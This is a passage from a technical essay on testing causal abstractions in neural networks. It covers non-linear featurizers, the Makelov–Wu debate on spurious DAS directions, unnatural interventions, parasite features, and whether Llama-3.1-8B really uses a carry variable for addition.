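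A second causal model could include the exception, with a variable that is "same" for matching faces and for this one pair. It would agree with the network on every trial. But the network's state would not be a mistake under this model, because the variable would have the value the model specifies for that pair. Anyone who wants to call the state an error has to prefer the first causal model, even though it is less accurate.

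Geiger and colleagues give two possible reasons for this preference. A larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, in which case the first causal model would describe the behavior the network tends towards. The first causal model is also simpler, and simpler algorithms may predict more.

A researcher can test both reasons. If the first is right, further training on other examples should tend to remove the exception. Such training can't help with a network whose weights are fixed, unless something outside the network corrects its answers. To test the second, the researcher can compare the two causal models on new inputs. If the network handles new faces correctly, the exception was an isolated error, and the simpler model loses little by leaving it out. If the network also confuses other faces that look alike, a causal model with a rule about similar faces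 would predict better, and the failures would be evidence of a different algorithm.

There is some evidence that imperfect causal models can predict behavior on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and co-authors, in which locating causal variables inside language models helped predict whether the models would answer variants of a task correctly. One variant changed the currency in the price question from the Alpaca study.

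Interventions test for misrepresentation more directly. If the network is wrong because it has stored "same" for two different faces, swapping in the value from another pair of different faces should correct the answer. Swapping the wrong value into other inputs should produce the same kind of error. If neither happens, the mistake probably comes from elsewhere in the network.

This test needs inputs that the network gets wrong, and researchers often filter these out. A wrong carry always makes the answer to a sum wrong, so a miscomputed carry on either input can't explain a failed carry swap on filtered data. Filtering does miss some errors, such as a wrong value for "A and B" in "(A and B) or C" when C is true, because the answer is still right. But misrepresented values can't explain most low scores on filtered data, and in those cases the causal model or the alignment must be wrong for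 at least some inputs.

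## Can a flexible enough featurizer make any network pass?

The missing carry in Gemma-2 is one reason to try non-linear featurizers, which some researchers already use. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains a non-linear invertible map on interchange interventions.

More flexibility also makes the test easier to pass. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly weak assumptions that if a featurizer only has to be invertible, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. They also trained flexible featurizers and got near-perfect scores on language models with random weights.

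### Five assumptions

The theorem covers all interchange interventions, including swaps of several variables at once. It assumes the following:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Text meets this condition because every prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
2. The network keeps different inputs apart, so that no two of them produce the same activations at any layer.
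3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the hidden vector makes it the single most probable one.
4. The network is large enough to give each causal variable a coordinate of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The third assumption can fail because some language models have tokens that cannot be the most probable output for any hidden vector, though this is rare in practice.

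The fifth is necessary because a featurizer can't change an ordinary run. Without a swap, applying $\mathcal{F}$ and then $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ returns the original vector, so the network's mistakes remain.

### Why the proof works

The first small AND network from the opening section illustrates the idea. It computes two hidden numbers and outputs True when $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1. We number its inputs 1 to 4 in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). We then choose a featurizer that gives the hidden vector for input $i$ the new coordinates $(i, i)$, and use the first coordinate as the feature.

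Swapping this feature from counterfactual input $j$ into base input $i$ gives the coordinates $(j, i)$. If $i \neq j$, no input produces these coordinates, so the featurizer can map them back to any hidden vector not already assigned to other coordinates.

Suppose the base is (1, 0) and the counterfactual is (0, 0), so the swap gives (1, 3). In the causal model that copies both inputs, fixing the first variable to 0 makes the output False. A featurizer that maps (1, 3) to a vector with a sum below 1 passes this trial. Choosing a suitable vector for each of the 12 such mixed combinations gives the first variable an IIA of 100%. In the network's own coordinates, 3 of that variable's 16 trials failed.

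A different algorithm for AND can also score 100%. It checks whether the two inputs are equal and then whether the first is true, so the causal variable now records equality. The inputs in (0, 0) are equal, so fixing the variable to "equal" on the base (1, 0) makes the algorithm output True. A second featurizer matches this output by mapping (1, 3) to a vector with a sum above 1. The network's weights are the same in both cases. Each featurizer contains the answers its causal model requires, and the network only converts the chosen vector into True or False.

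The general proof does this layer by layer. Countably many inputs produce only countably many hidden vectors, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. A featurizer can therefore give each hidden vector its own number in every coordinate, so any one coordinate is enough to identify the hidden vector and therefore the value of any causal variable. The spare coordinate identifies the base input in the same way.

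After a swap, the coordinates together determine what the causal model would output. By the third assumption, some hidden vector makes the network give that output. A small enough change to this vector leaves the top answer the same, so uncountably many vectors would work. Each mixed combination of coordinates can therefore have its own vector, which keeps the map invertible. For the base 17+25 and the counterfactual 30+47, the featurizer in effect has an entry that maps this pair of sums to a vector that makes the network output 32.

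### Small networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can produce such maps. They used reversible residual networks (RevNets), which are invertible by design and become more flexible with more layers, and compared them with linear featurizers like those in DAS and with a search over the network's own neurons.

Their first task came from the original DAS experiments. It was hierarchical equality, in which the network compares two pairs of objects. Each object is a list of four random numbers, and the network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons. They trained the featurizers on 1.28 million interventions and tested them on 10,000 others.

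On trained networks with over 99% accuracy, the linear featurizers' IIA for the two match variables dropped substantially at the third layer, while a ten-layer RevNet featurizer's IIA was close to 100% at every layer. The linear scores had seemed to show where the network keeps these variables in usable form, but this pattern disappeared with the more flexible featurizer.

The most flexible featurizer reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights. Guessing would give about 50%, since half of the correct answers are yes. The 80% is the best of five runs, so a featurizer can score well on an untrained network, but we can't tell from this result how often that happens.

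Another experiment used networks whose algorithms were known. The task was to evaluate "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C each state whether two objects match. A network can compute the two ANDs first, or it can use the equivalent form "B and (A or C)". Sutter and colleagues trained a separate network to use each algorithm, by training its weights on interchange interventions so that its second layer contained that algorithm's variables. They tested both algorithms on both networks. The table shows approximate IIA from the second layer onwards, in percent.

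| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Featurizer | IIA for "(A and B) or (B and C)" | IIA for "B and (A or C)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | linear | 100 | 75 |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | RevNet | nearly 100 | nearly 100 |
| B and (A or C) | linear | 65 | 100 |
| B and (A or C) | RevNet | 100 | 100 |

The linear featurizer identified the right algorithm both times, but the RevNet could not distinguish the two algorithms. This is stronger evidence than the result on random weights, because here the network solves the task and the wrong algorithm still passes. The comparison favors the linear featurizer, though, since the training put each variable in its own set of neurons, and ordinary training might not separate them so cleanly.

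### Language models with random weights

For indirect object identification (IOI), Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Their causal model has only one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and the causal model outputs the other name. The score compares only the first tokens of the two names, so guessing would again give about 50%. Each intervention swapped half of the coordinates at the middle layer.

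With random weights, all four models reached a near-perfect IIA. After full training, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters could do the task. The RevNet could also align the causal model with the two smaller models, though less well than when their weights were random. Sutter and colleagues suggest that hidden vectors in small models may come to point in similar directions late in training, which would make the information in them harder for the featurizer to use.

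A model that fails the task violates the fifth assumption, but it can still score well because most of its score comes from trials with a swap. In those trials, the featurizer can construct hidden vectors that lead to the right name, even if the model would never produce them itself.

The required flexibility changed across the training checkpoints of the largest model, which began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

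| Featurizer | IIA on the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer RevNet | near-perfect at every checkpoint, including random weights |
| Four-layer RevNet | similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| One- and two-layer RevNets | perfect only later in training |
| Linear | close to perfect only once training was complete |

The linear score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. It therefore gives some information about what the model has learned, whereas the eight-layer score gives almost none.

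Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on versions of the largest model trained from five other random seeds. For one version that had learned the task, the RevNets found no good alignment. The researchers think the problem was probably the search, which they had not tuned much. In these experiments, IIA often stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly, so a search that stops too early can miss an alignment. A low score from a RevNet is therefore weak evidence against an algorithm.

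### The case that stayed near 50%

One algorithm for hierarchical equality failed with every featurizer. It copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. IIA stayed around 50%, even with the ten-layer RevNet.

The trained network had not lost the information about the first object. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million inputs through it, repeated this with ten seeds, and never found two inputs with the same hidden vector. They concluded that the RevNet lacked the capacity for the complicated map that the proof describes. When trained on the full training set, the RevNet reached an IIA of no more than 55%, even on the training interventions. When trained on only 1,000 interventions, it reached over 99% on them, presumably by memorizing them.

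They also measured distances between hidden vectors. At the third layer, the closest two inputs with the same match variables were 0.00033 apart, and the closest two with different match variables were 0.015 apart, about 45 times as far. In the raw inputs, the second distance was only about twice the first. The network had therefore placed inputs closer together when they differ in their objects but not in whether the pairs match.

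The RevNet could use the match variables, which the network needs for its answer, but not the details of the first object, which the network had almost discarded. A featurizer of limited size can therefore still rule out some algorithms, though it did not rule out the wrong one in the experiment with known algorithms.

### Existing and learned maps

The featurizer in the proof is a lookup table with an entry for every possible swap. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn this table from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Held-out test data might therefore reveal a featurizer that supplies the answers itself.

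Testing on held-out data did not solve the problem in these experiments. Except for the training-set scores in the 50% case, all the IIA figures above come from interventions that the featurizers had not seen in training, so the featurizers must have learned something more general than a lookup table of training examples. For IOI, they may have learned to detect the order of the names and to find hidden vectors that produce each name. Even a random network preserves the words of the prompt in its hidden vectors, so both abilities could carry over to new sentences with names seen in training.

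A further experiment supports this explanation. Sutter and colleagues split the data so that no name appeared in both the training and test sets. The featurizers then failed to find an alignment on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the fully trained model, the RevNet still scored 100%, and the linear featurizer did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which testing on new sentences had not done.

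This result comes from one model at one layer. In hierarchical equality, every object is a fresh list of random numbers, so the test objects were presumably also new, yet the random network still passed 80% of trials. Whether an input counts as new depends on what the featurizer could have learned from the old ones. A new list of numbers from the same range may be much easier for it to handle than a name with a different token.

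### The older debate about probes

Researchers had a similar problem with probes, the classifiers that predict a property from a hidden vector. If a simple probe predicts a word's part of speech, the network has probably made that information easy to read. A large probe might instead learn to infer the part of speech from the word's identity, so its accuracy would partly reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computed. Sutter and colleagues argue that interventions were supposed to overcome the limits of probes, but that a flexible featurizer brings the problem back.

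One of several remedies from the probing literature is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. In a control task, each word gets a random label, and the same kind of probe has to predict it. The probe can do this only by memorizing the labels, so if it scores high, a high score on the real property is not very informative.

A control task for featurizers could give every city a random partner and require the network to name the country of Tokyo's partner when Tokyo is swapped in. The network has no reason to store these pairings, so if a featurizer can learn them, it could also supply the correct answers in the real task. Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts applied control tasks to interventions in 2024.

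A featurizer can also be tested on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Unlike a control task, which pairs the trained network with an arbitrary variable, this test keeps the real variable. On IOI with familiar names, the eight-layer RevNet scores nearly 100% whether the network is trained or has random weights, so its score is almost no evidence that the trained network learned the variable.

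Another remedy is to penalize complexity. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels using a probe, which penalizes probes that need a lot of data or a long description. Linear featurizers would not necessarily count as simple by this measure, since specifying a 16-dimensional subspace of Alpaca's 4,096-number vectors takes $16\times(4096-16)=65{,}280$ numbers.

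Tiago Pimentel and co-authors (2020) instead measured accuracy at many levels of complexity. The experiments on the Pythia checkpoints and the logic task did the same for featurizers. In the logic task, on a network trained in the ordinary way, a one-layer RevNet with a hidden size of only 4 scored almost perfectly for "(A and B) or (B and C)". No one-layer RevNet of any size scored perfectly for "B and (A or C)" at the network's second layer. Ten-layer RevNets scored almost perfectly for both. The conclusion therefore depends on how many layers the researcher allows the RevNet to have, and there is no agreed rule for choosing that number.

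Sutter and colleagues note that the debate about probes never settled this trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They are inclined to read their Pythia results as support for linear representations, because the linear featurizer's IIA follows the model's accuracy most closely, but they admit they can't justify this reading formally. The linear featurizer's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

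### Restricting the featurizer

One reply to the theorem is to allow only certain maps, usually linear ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. This restriction has worked well so far, and later layers can easily read linear features.

A method limited to linear featurizers will miss anything stored in another form. In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols as a sum of vectors. The direction of each vector encodes the symbol, and its magnitude encodes the position, so no linear subspace isolates a single position. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but most searches have used linear methods, which could not have found one.

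Restricting featurizers to linear maps also makes the conclusion partly circular, because a researcher who considers only linear features can't use the results to show that networks store features linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some linear maps also produce spurious features, so linearity doesn't guarantee that a feature is genuine.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, suggest a different limit on featurizers. They start from a network description in which each causal variable has its own block of coordinates. The changes of coordinates that preserve every abstraction built on those blocks are those that apply an invertible map, linear or not, within each block and then reorder the coordinates. A map that mixes blocks breaks at least one such abstraction.

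Their example has two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The new coordinates are $y_2=x_2$ and $y_1$, which is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. Setting $x_1$ to 0 requires copying the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$. No fixed value of $y_1$ has the same effect, so $x_1$ no longer has its own coordinate.

This result suggests that mixing variables is a greater danger than non-linearity. However, it assumes that the researcher already has the right blocks, which the featurizer is meant to find.

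### Demanding generalization

Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem and compare it to older triviality arguments in philosophy. They accept that an unrestricted featurizer establishes a minimal sense in which the network implements the algorithm, because it gives complete control over the outputs that the algorithm describes. But they deny that this is enough for a good explanation, which should also predict what the network does on new inputs, on variants of the task and after further training.

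If a network compares pairs of shapes and faces by first checking whether each pair matches, the same variables should also work for arrows that point up or down, while a lookup table of known swaps would not.

They also write that even multi-layer reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn the required maps. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but the RevNets did learn the maps in most of the other experiments.

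Requiring a featurizer to generalize leaves room for non-linear features, but someone has to decide how different the test inputs must be from the training inputs. For IOI, new sentences were too easy a test, unlike new names. A failure could mean that the featurizer overfitted or that the network handles the new inputs by another method. Even success may not identify a single algorithm, since in the experiment with two known algorithms, both passed on held-out data.

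### What MIB permits

MIB accepts non-linear features. It requires featurizers to be invertible, but this doesn't exclude the featurizers in the theorem, which are invertible too. Mueller and colleagues also exclude examples that the network gets wrong, so the network solves the task on the remaining data, as the theorem's fifth assumption requires.

MIB's private test sets require some generalization. The IOI set contains new names, the kind of change that exposed the random Pythia model, but MIB doesn't score that task by IIA. In the arithmetic task, new sums still consist of familiar numbers, because there are only about a hundred one- or two-digit numbers and tens of thousands of training examples.

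A RevNet could therefore raise the carry score on Gemma-2 without showing that the model uses a carry. The score would be better evidence if the same search did much worse on a copy of Gemma-2 with random weights, and if the feature also worked for numbers left out of the RevNet's training.

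## Can a linear feature score well and still be spurious?

Restricting featurizers to linear maps excludes the lookup tables from the previous section, but a linear feature can still pass the test for the wrong reason. It can combine a direction that distinguishes inputs with one that changes the output, even if the network never connects the two. Researchers have argued about such features since 2023. In November 2026, one group found a linear feature that passes the test for MIB's carry variable, although the network apparently doesn't use it to add.

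### One direction made from two

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described the problem for DAS in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A swap along a direction can succeed only if the base and counterfactual vectors differ along it and moving the vector along it changes the output. They pointed out that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources. It can be the sum of a "disconnected" direction, which separates the inputs but has no effect on later layers, and a "dormant" direction, which could change the output but has about the same value on every input. A swap along the sum uses the difference in the disconnected part to change the vector's value along the dormant direction.

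Consider a network that copies a number $x$. Its hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2+h_3$. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$, $h_2$ is always 0 when the network runs normally, and $h_3$ carries the number. Suppose the base input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5. Swapping $h_3$ gives $(1,0,5)$, so the output is 5, which is correct. Swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ adds $(2,2,0)$ to the base vector, which gives $(3,2,1)$. The output is then $2\times 2+1=5$, which is also correct, although $h_3$ hasn't changed.

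Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the two names in the MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each token on its own. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger space have no effect on later layers. For comparison, they trained a direction in the residual stream after the same layer.

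| Part swapped | Fall in the correct name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The lead is again measured in logits, and a fall of more than 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average. For the residual stream, the "ignored part" is whatever the three attention heads that copy the name don't read.

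Swapping the MLP direction has a large effect on the lead, but swapping the whole MLP vector, which includes that direction, has almost none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole. By that rule, the rest of the MLP vector must move the lead by about 55 points the opposite way, which cancels the direction's effect when the whole vector is swapped.

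Makelov and colleagues also found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This is hard to explain if such directions reflect something the MLP learned.

They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem because everything earlier layers have computed at a token passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the swap at that token. This was reassuring for the benchmarks, since most results in RAVEL and MIB come from the residual stream.

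### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly argue that a faithful feature will often include a part that the next layer ignores, because inputs can make hidden vectors vary along ignored dimensions too. In the copying network, for example, the vector varies along $(1,0,1)$, and the network ignores the first coordinate. Removing the ignored part could therefore make a faithful feature fail.

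Wu and colleagues illustrate this with $h_3$, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the faithful direction. The part of $h_3$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When Wu and colleagues use this shorter vector for the swap from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only a fifth of the effect remains.

However, this loss comes entirely from the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1 before they swap along it, and with rescaling the output is 5. The reply expects rescaling to make the loss larger. The rescaled test doesn't detect the spurious direction in this network either, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden vector, and removing the ignored part turns both candidates into that direction. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test is good. In GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 output dimensions, the test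 does distinguish the MLP direction from the residual-stream direction.

The general argument still holds after this correction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that which direction in the copying network counts as spurious depends on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer can give the spurious direction the role of the faithful one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network copies its input in two ways, as one might compute $x$ as $x-x+x$, and that both descriptions are correct. Makelov and colleagues answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also expect to find a direction like the spurious one in every MLP between two components that pass a feature to each other, and think it implausible that all those MLPs represent the feature.

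Wu and colleagues also object to the measure of success. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% right, so they interpret the result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the lead because several components may jointly determine the answer, and three with this much effect would change it. The objection is strong for benchmarks that use IIA, since this direction would have ranked near the bottom.

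A second experiment is harder to dismiss in this way. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions along which swapping activations changed the network's answer about a fact, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the network ignores, or when they swapped the whole MLP vector.

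### Outside the natural range

A swap that pushes a dormant direction gives the hidden vector a value that ordinary inputs don't produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that this is common. Suppose the natural vectors for some class fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the rightmost point and the second from the topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, which is outside the disc. Swaps like this are certain to stay inside the region of natural vectors only if that region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. The paper found that DAS, sparse autoencoders and adding the average difference between classes all produced unnatural vectors in real networks.

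These departures can be harmless, for example when later layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the unusual value has the right sign. They can also be harmful. The paper gives an example with three units, where the network chooses class A if any unit is active. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the network choose A for both class B vectors, but for one of them the choice depends entirely on a unit that no natural vector of either class activates. The same swap can also produce a third, wrong answer in a context the researcher hasn't tested.

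If a swap changes the output by an unnatural route, that undermines the claim that the network normally uses the feature, but it doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to control the output. The paper has no general method for telling which departures are harmful, but it proposes an extra training loss that pulls the vector after a swap towards the average of natural vectors with the intended values. On Alpaca's price task, a small amount of this loss made the vectors more natural without lowering IIA.

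In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases where the right verdict is known by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt but can become active when a swap pushes the network outside its usual range. Turning them off shows whether a successful swap depended on them.

One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence about someone such as a king or a queen. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models, between 81% and 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, excluding a type of pathway that keeps every neuron within its normal range. DAS readily uses a shortcut if one is available. The distance between the swapped vector and its nearest natural neighbor didn't reveal these cases. On this task, swaps that worked through a planted pathway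 tended to be closer to natural vectors than other successful swaps.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers. They limited each neuron in those layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the network's preference for its answer remained. The test identified the planted pathways well when single neurons left their range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

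These results don't establish how often unmodified networks contain such shortcuts. In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on neurons outside their usual range. But Liu and Chen also tested Qwen2.5-7B on a task about singular and plural verbs, preventing DAS from using the genuine feature and the main directions of variation. About 30% of the swaps that still succeeded at the final token depended on neurons outside their usual range. The test would miss a shortcut that keeps every neuron in range.

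### How a parasite feature works

*Parasite Features* describes spurious features that don't need a dormant direction. The paper begins with a thought experiment about an ordinary English language model, which continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Some direction in its hidden vector controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The thought experiment then adds a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's output stays the same on every input.

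Suppose the number direction has the value −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones, and the model outputs a plural verb when the value is above 0. The candidate feature is the direction halfway between the number direction and the new neuron, which encodes gender. The base input is "The man next to the counter", and the counterfactual input is "The woman next to the counter". Their vectors differ by 2 on the gender neuron and not at all on the number direction. Swapping the candidate feature's value from the counterfactual into the base adds 1 to both, so the number direction goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model outputs "are". Someone who saw only this output could conclude that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural.

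A real network doesn't need the extra neuron, because its hidden vectors contain a lot of information that any one task doesn't use. *Parasite Features* distinguishes discriminative directions, which separate the inputs, as the gender neuron does, from steering directions, which control the output. A parasite feature combines one of each, although the two are causally unrelated in the network.

The spurious features that Makelov and colleagues described are a special case. In general, the network may use the discriminative direction for something else, such as choosing "he" or "she", and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. The vector after a swap can then be close to one the network naturally produces for other inputs, so checks for unnatural vectors may miss the problem. Parasite features can also occur in the residual stream.

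### What the theorem requires

A rotation reads and writes along the same direction. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1 and $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_c$ are the base and counterfactual vectors, a swap along $\mathbf{v}$ gives

$$\mathbf{h}_b+\langle\mathbf{v},\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_b\rangle\,\mathbf{v}$$

The angle brackets measure how far apart the two vectors are along $\mathbf{v}$. This swap can never move the base vector further than the distance between $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_c$. An invertible linear map that isn't a rotation can read along one direction, $\mathbf{r}$, and write along another, $\mathbf{w}$:

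$$\mathbf{h}_b+\langle\mathbf{r},\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_b\rangle\,\mathbf{w},\qquad \langle\mathbf{r},\mathbf{w}\rangle=1$$

The proof in *Parasite Features* uses a map that reads along the discriminative direction $\mathbf{d}$. If the steering direction $\mathbf{s}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}$, the map writes along $\mathbf{d}+\lambda\mathbf{s}$. A swap then moves the vector along $\mathbf{s}$ by $\lambda$ times the difference along $\mathbf{d}$, and $\lambda$ can be as large as needed.

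The theorem assumes that the inputs form two classes, one above $\delta$ and the other below $-\delta$ on the discriminative direction. It also assumes that the output has one value above $\tau$ on the steering direction and the other value below $-\tau$. Finally, some $\lambda$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{m+\tau}{2\delta}<\lambda<\frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Here $m$ is the largest distance of any natural vector from zero along $\mathbf{s}$, and $g$ is the smallest gap between a natural vector and a threshold. The spread $\sigma$ is the largest difference along $\mathbf{d}$ between two inputs of the same class. The lower limit makes every swap between classes cross the threshold, and the upper limit prevents any swap within a class from crossing it.

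Suppose the classes lie beyond ±1 on $\mathbf{d}$ and each has a spread of 0.2. Suppose also that natural vectors lie between −1 and 1 along $\mathbf{s}$, and the thresholds are at ±4. Then $m=1$, $\tau=4$ and $g=3$, so any $\lambda$ between 2.5 and 15 satisfies the condition. The condition is easy to meet when the classes form tight clusters.

The paper has a second theorem for rotations, whose conditions are stricter because a rotation can't amplify the difference. In this example, the rotation from that proof would move a vector by at most 2.2 along $\mathbf{s}$, but reaching a threshold takes at least 3. Rotations are therefore safer than general linear maps, though they can also produce parasite features if the classes are far enough apart.

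Both also require the network's ordinary answers to match the algorithm's, as the theorem in the previous section does, although their statements omit this condition. A competent English model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", so an algorithm that outputs "are" can't be an exact causal abstraction of it. The gender example can therefore only show that swaps have the predicted effect. The carry example doesn't have this limitation, because Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

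### Gender and verb number in Pythia-1b

The experiments in *Parasite Features* use maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map, which the paper calls "rotation+linear", rotates the hidden vector and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. The swap changes one of those two.

For the language model Pythia-1b, the researchers wrote sentences with singular subjects and trained the map to make a feminine subject produce a plural verb. They used 400 pairs for training and 50 for testing, and made the swap at the subject's last token. Because a sentence can continue grammatically in many ways, they measured, instead of IIA, the change in the odds of one verb form against the other. Rotation+linear had a strong effect across the layers and worked best at layer 4. A plain rotation had a weaker but not negligible effect.

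In Qwen2-1.5B, rotation+linear multiplied the odds by about 17 at its best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12. An ordinary DAS rotation may therefore find parasite features too, though the paper leaves open whether that happened here. Even a twelvefold change in the odds may not change which verb is most probable, so none of these figures establishes a high IIA.

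A further experiment made the topic of a sentence control the sentiment that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to it. Copying the feature's value from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into the same sentence about a concert was meant to make the network more likely to label the sentiment negative. On test sentences with new nouns and adjectives, such swaps multiplied the odds of the intended answer by 37. Swaps between two sentences on the same topic should have had no effect, but they changed the odds by a factor of about four.

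Testing on new words doesn't expose this feature as spurious, though it exposed some featurizers in the previous section. The network represents both topic and sentiment, so each half of the feature generalizes to new words, and only the connection between them is false.

### The carry in Llama-3.1-8B

The carry is the more important case because researchers had proposed it as a real variable. MIB's best baseline, DAS, reached 65% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B at its best layer. *Parasite Features* used training and test sets the same size as MIB's and swapped at the last token of the prompt. At layer 20, rotation+linear reached at least 96.6% on held-out sums.

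The same kind of map did equally well on hypotheses that are clearly false. The researchers kept a feature that depends on the carry but changed the amount it adds to the answer from 10 to some other number. If it adds 7, for example, swapping a carry of 0 into 17+25 should change the answer from 42 to 35. No sensible method of addition has a variable that adds 7 when there is a carry, yet accuracy was at least 96.6% for every number from 1 to 10.

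This test works like the control tasks for probes in the previous section. If it gives nearly the same score to "adds 7" and "adds 10", a high score is no reason to prefer the correct rule. Similar scores don't prove that the version with 10 is spurious, since a flexible map might learn the false versions even in a network with a real carry variable.

### Intervention maps

*Parasite Features* also tests values of the feature between and beyond those that occur naturally. The two coordinates in the linear part of the map form a plane. For each point on a grid in that plane, the researchers moved the hidden vector of a random test prompt to that point and recorded how the output changed.

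For the carry, the natural prompts form two clusters, one with a carry and one without. Both lie in a region where the answer doesn't change. The regions where the answer goes up or down by 10 are on either side, in the perpendicular direction. Swapping one coordinate moves a prompt from the middle region into one of the outer ones. The map for gender and verb number has the same structure.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same type of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement. The singular and plural clusters each lie inside the region that produces their own verb form. A swap moves a singular prompt to where the plural prompts already are, and the network outputs a plural verb. One would expect this if the network itself uses the feature.

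The positions of the clusters are better evidence than the right angle between the two directions. The linear part of the map stretches the plane, which can change angles but can't move a cluster from one region into another. Directions that look perpendicular in the picture may therefore not be perpendicular in the network.

The carry map also suggests a simpler check, swapping both coordinates instead of one. The prompt should then land in the other natural cluster, where the map shows no change, so the answer to 17+25 should stay 42. If the plane contained a real carry feature, the swap should still change the answer to 32. An unchanged answer would match the pattern in GPT-2's MLP, where a part had an effect that the whole lacked.

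Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a similar check with the full hidden vector. They found that swapping one-dimensional DAS features often had a larger effect than swapping the full vector at the same place, including where the full swap had no significant effect. Their comparison suits tasks where the expected answer is the counterfactual input's own answer. It suits the carry less well, because a successful full swap from 30+47 would change the answer to 77 rather than 32.

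### Removing the carry subspace

If Llama-3.1-8B used this feature to add, removing it should cause errors. The researchers set both coordinates of the plane to zero at layer 20 and let the later layers run as usual. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points.

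The drop is about two and a half standard deviations below the random average, so the plane may play a small role. But nearly half of random two-digit sums have a carry, so a network that had lost its only record of the carry should get far more than 0.3% of them wrong.

The researchers acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, since language models can compensate for missing components. Later layers might recover the carry from another token or recompute it. Such a backup would have to correct the answer when the feature is zero but not when it has a definite wrong value, because swaps succeed almost every time. That is possible if the network treats zero as missing information. Replacing both coordinates with their values from another sum would avoid this problem, because the network would receive a natural value that is sometimes wrong.

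### Are the two directions unrelated?

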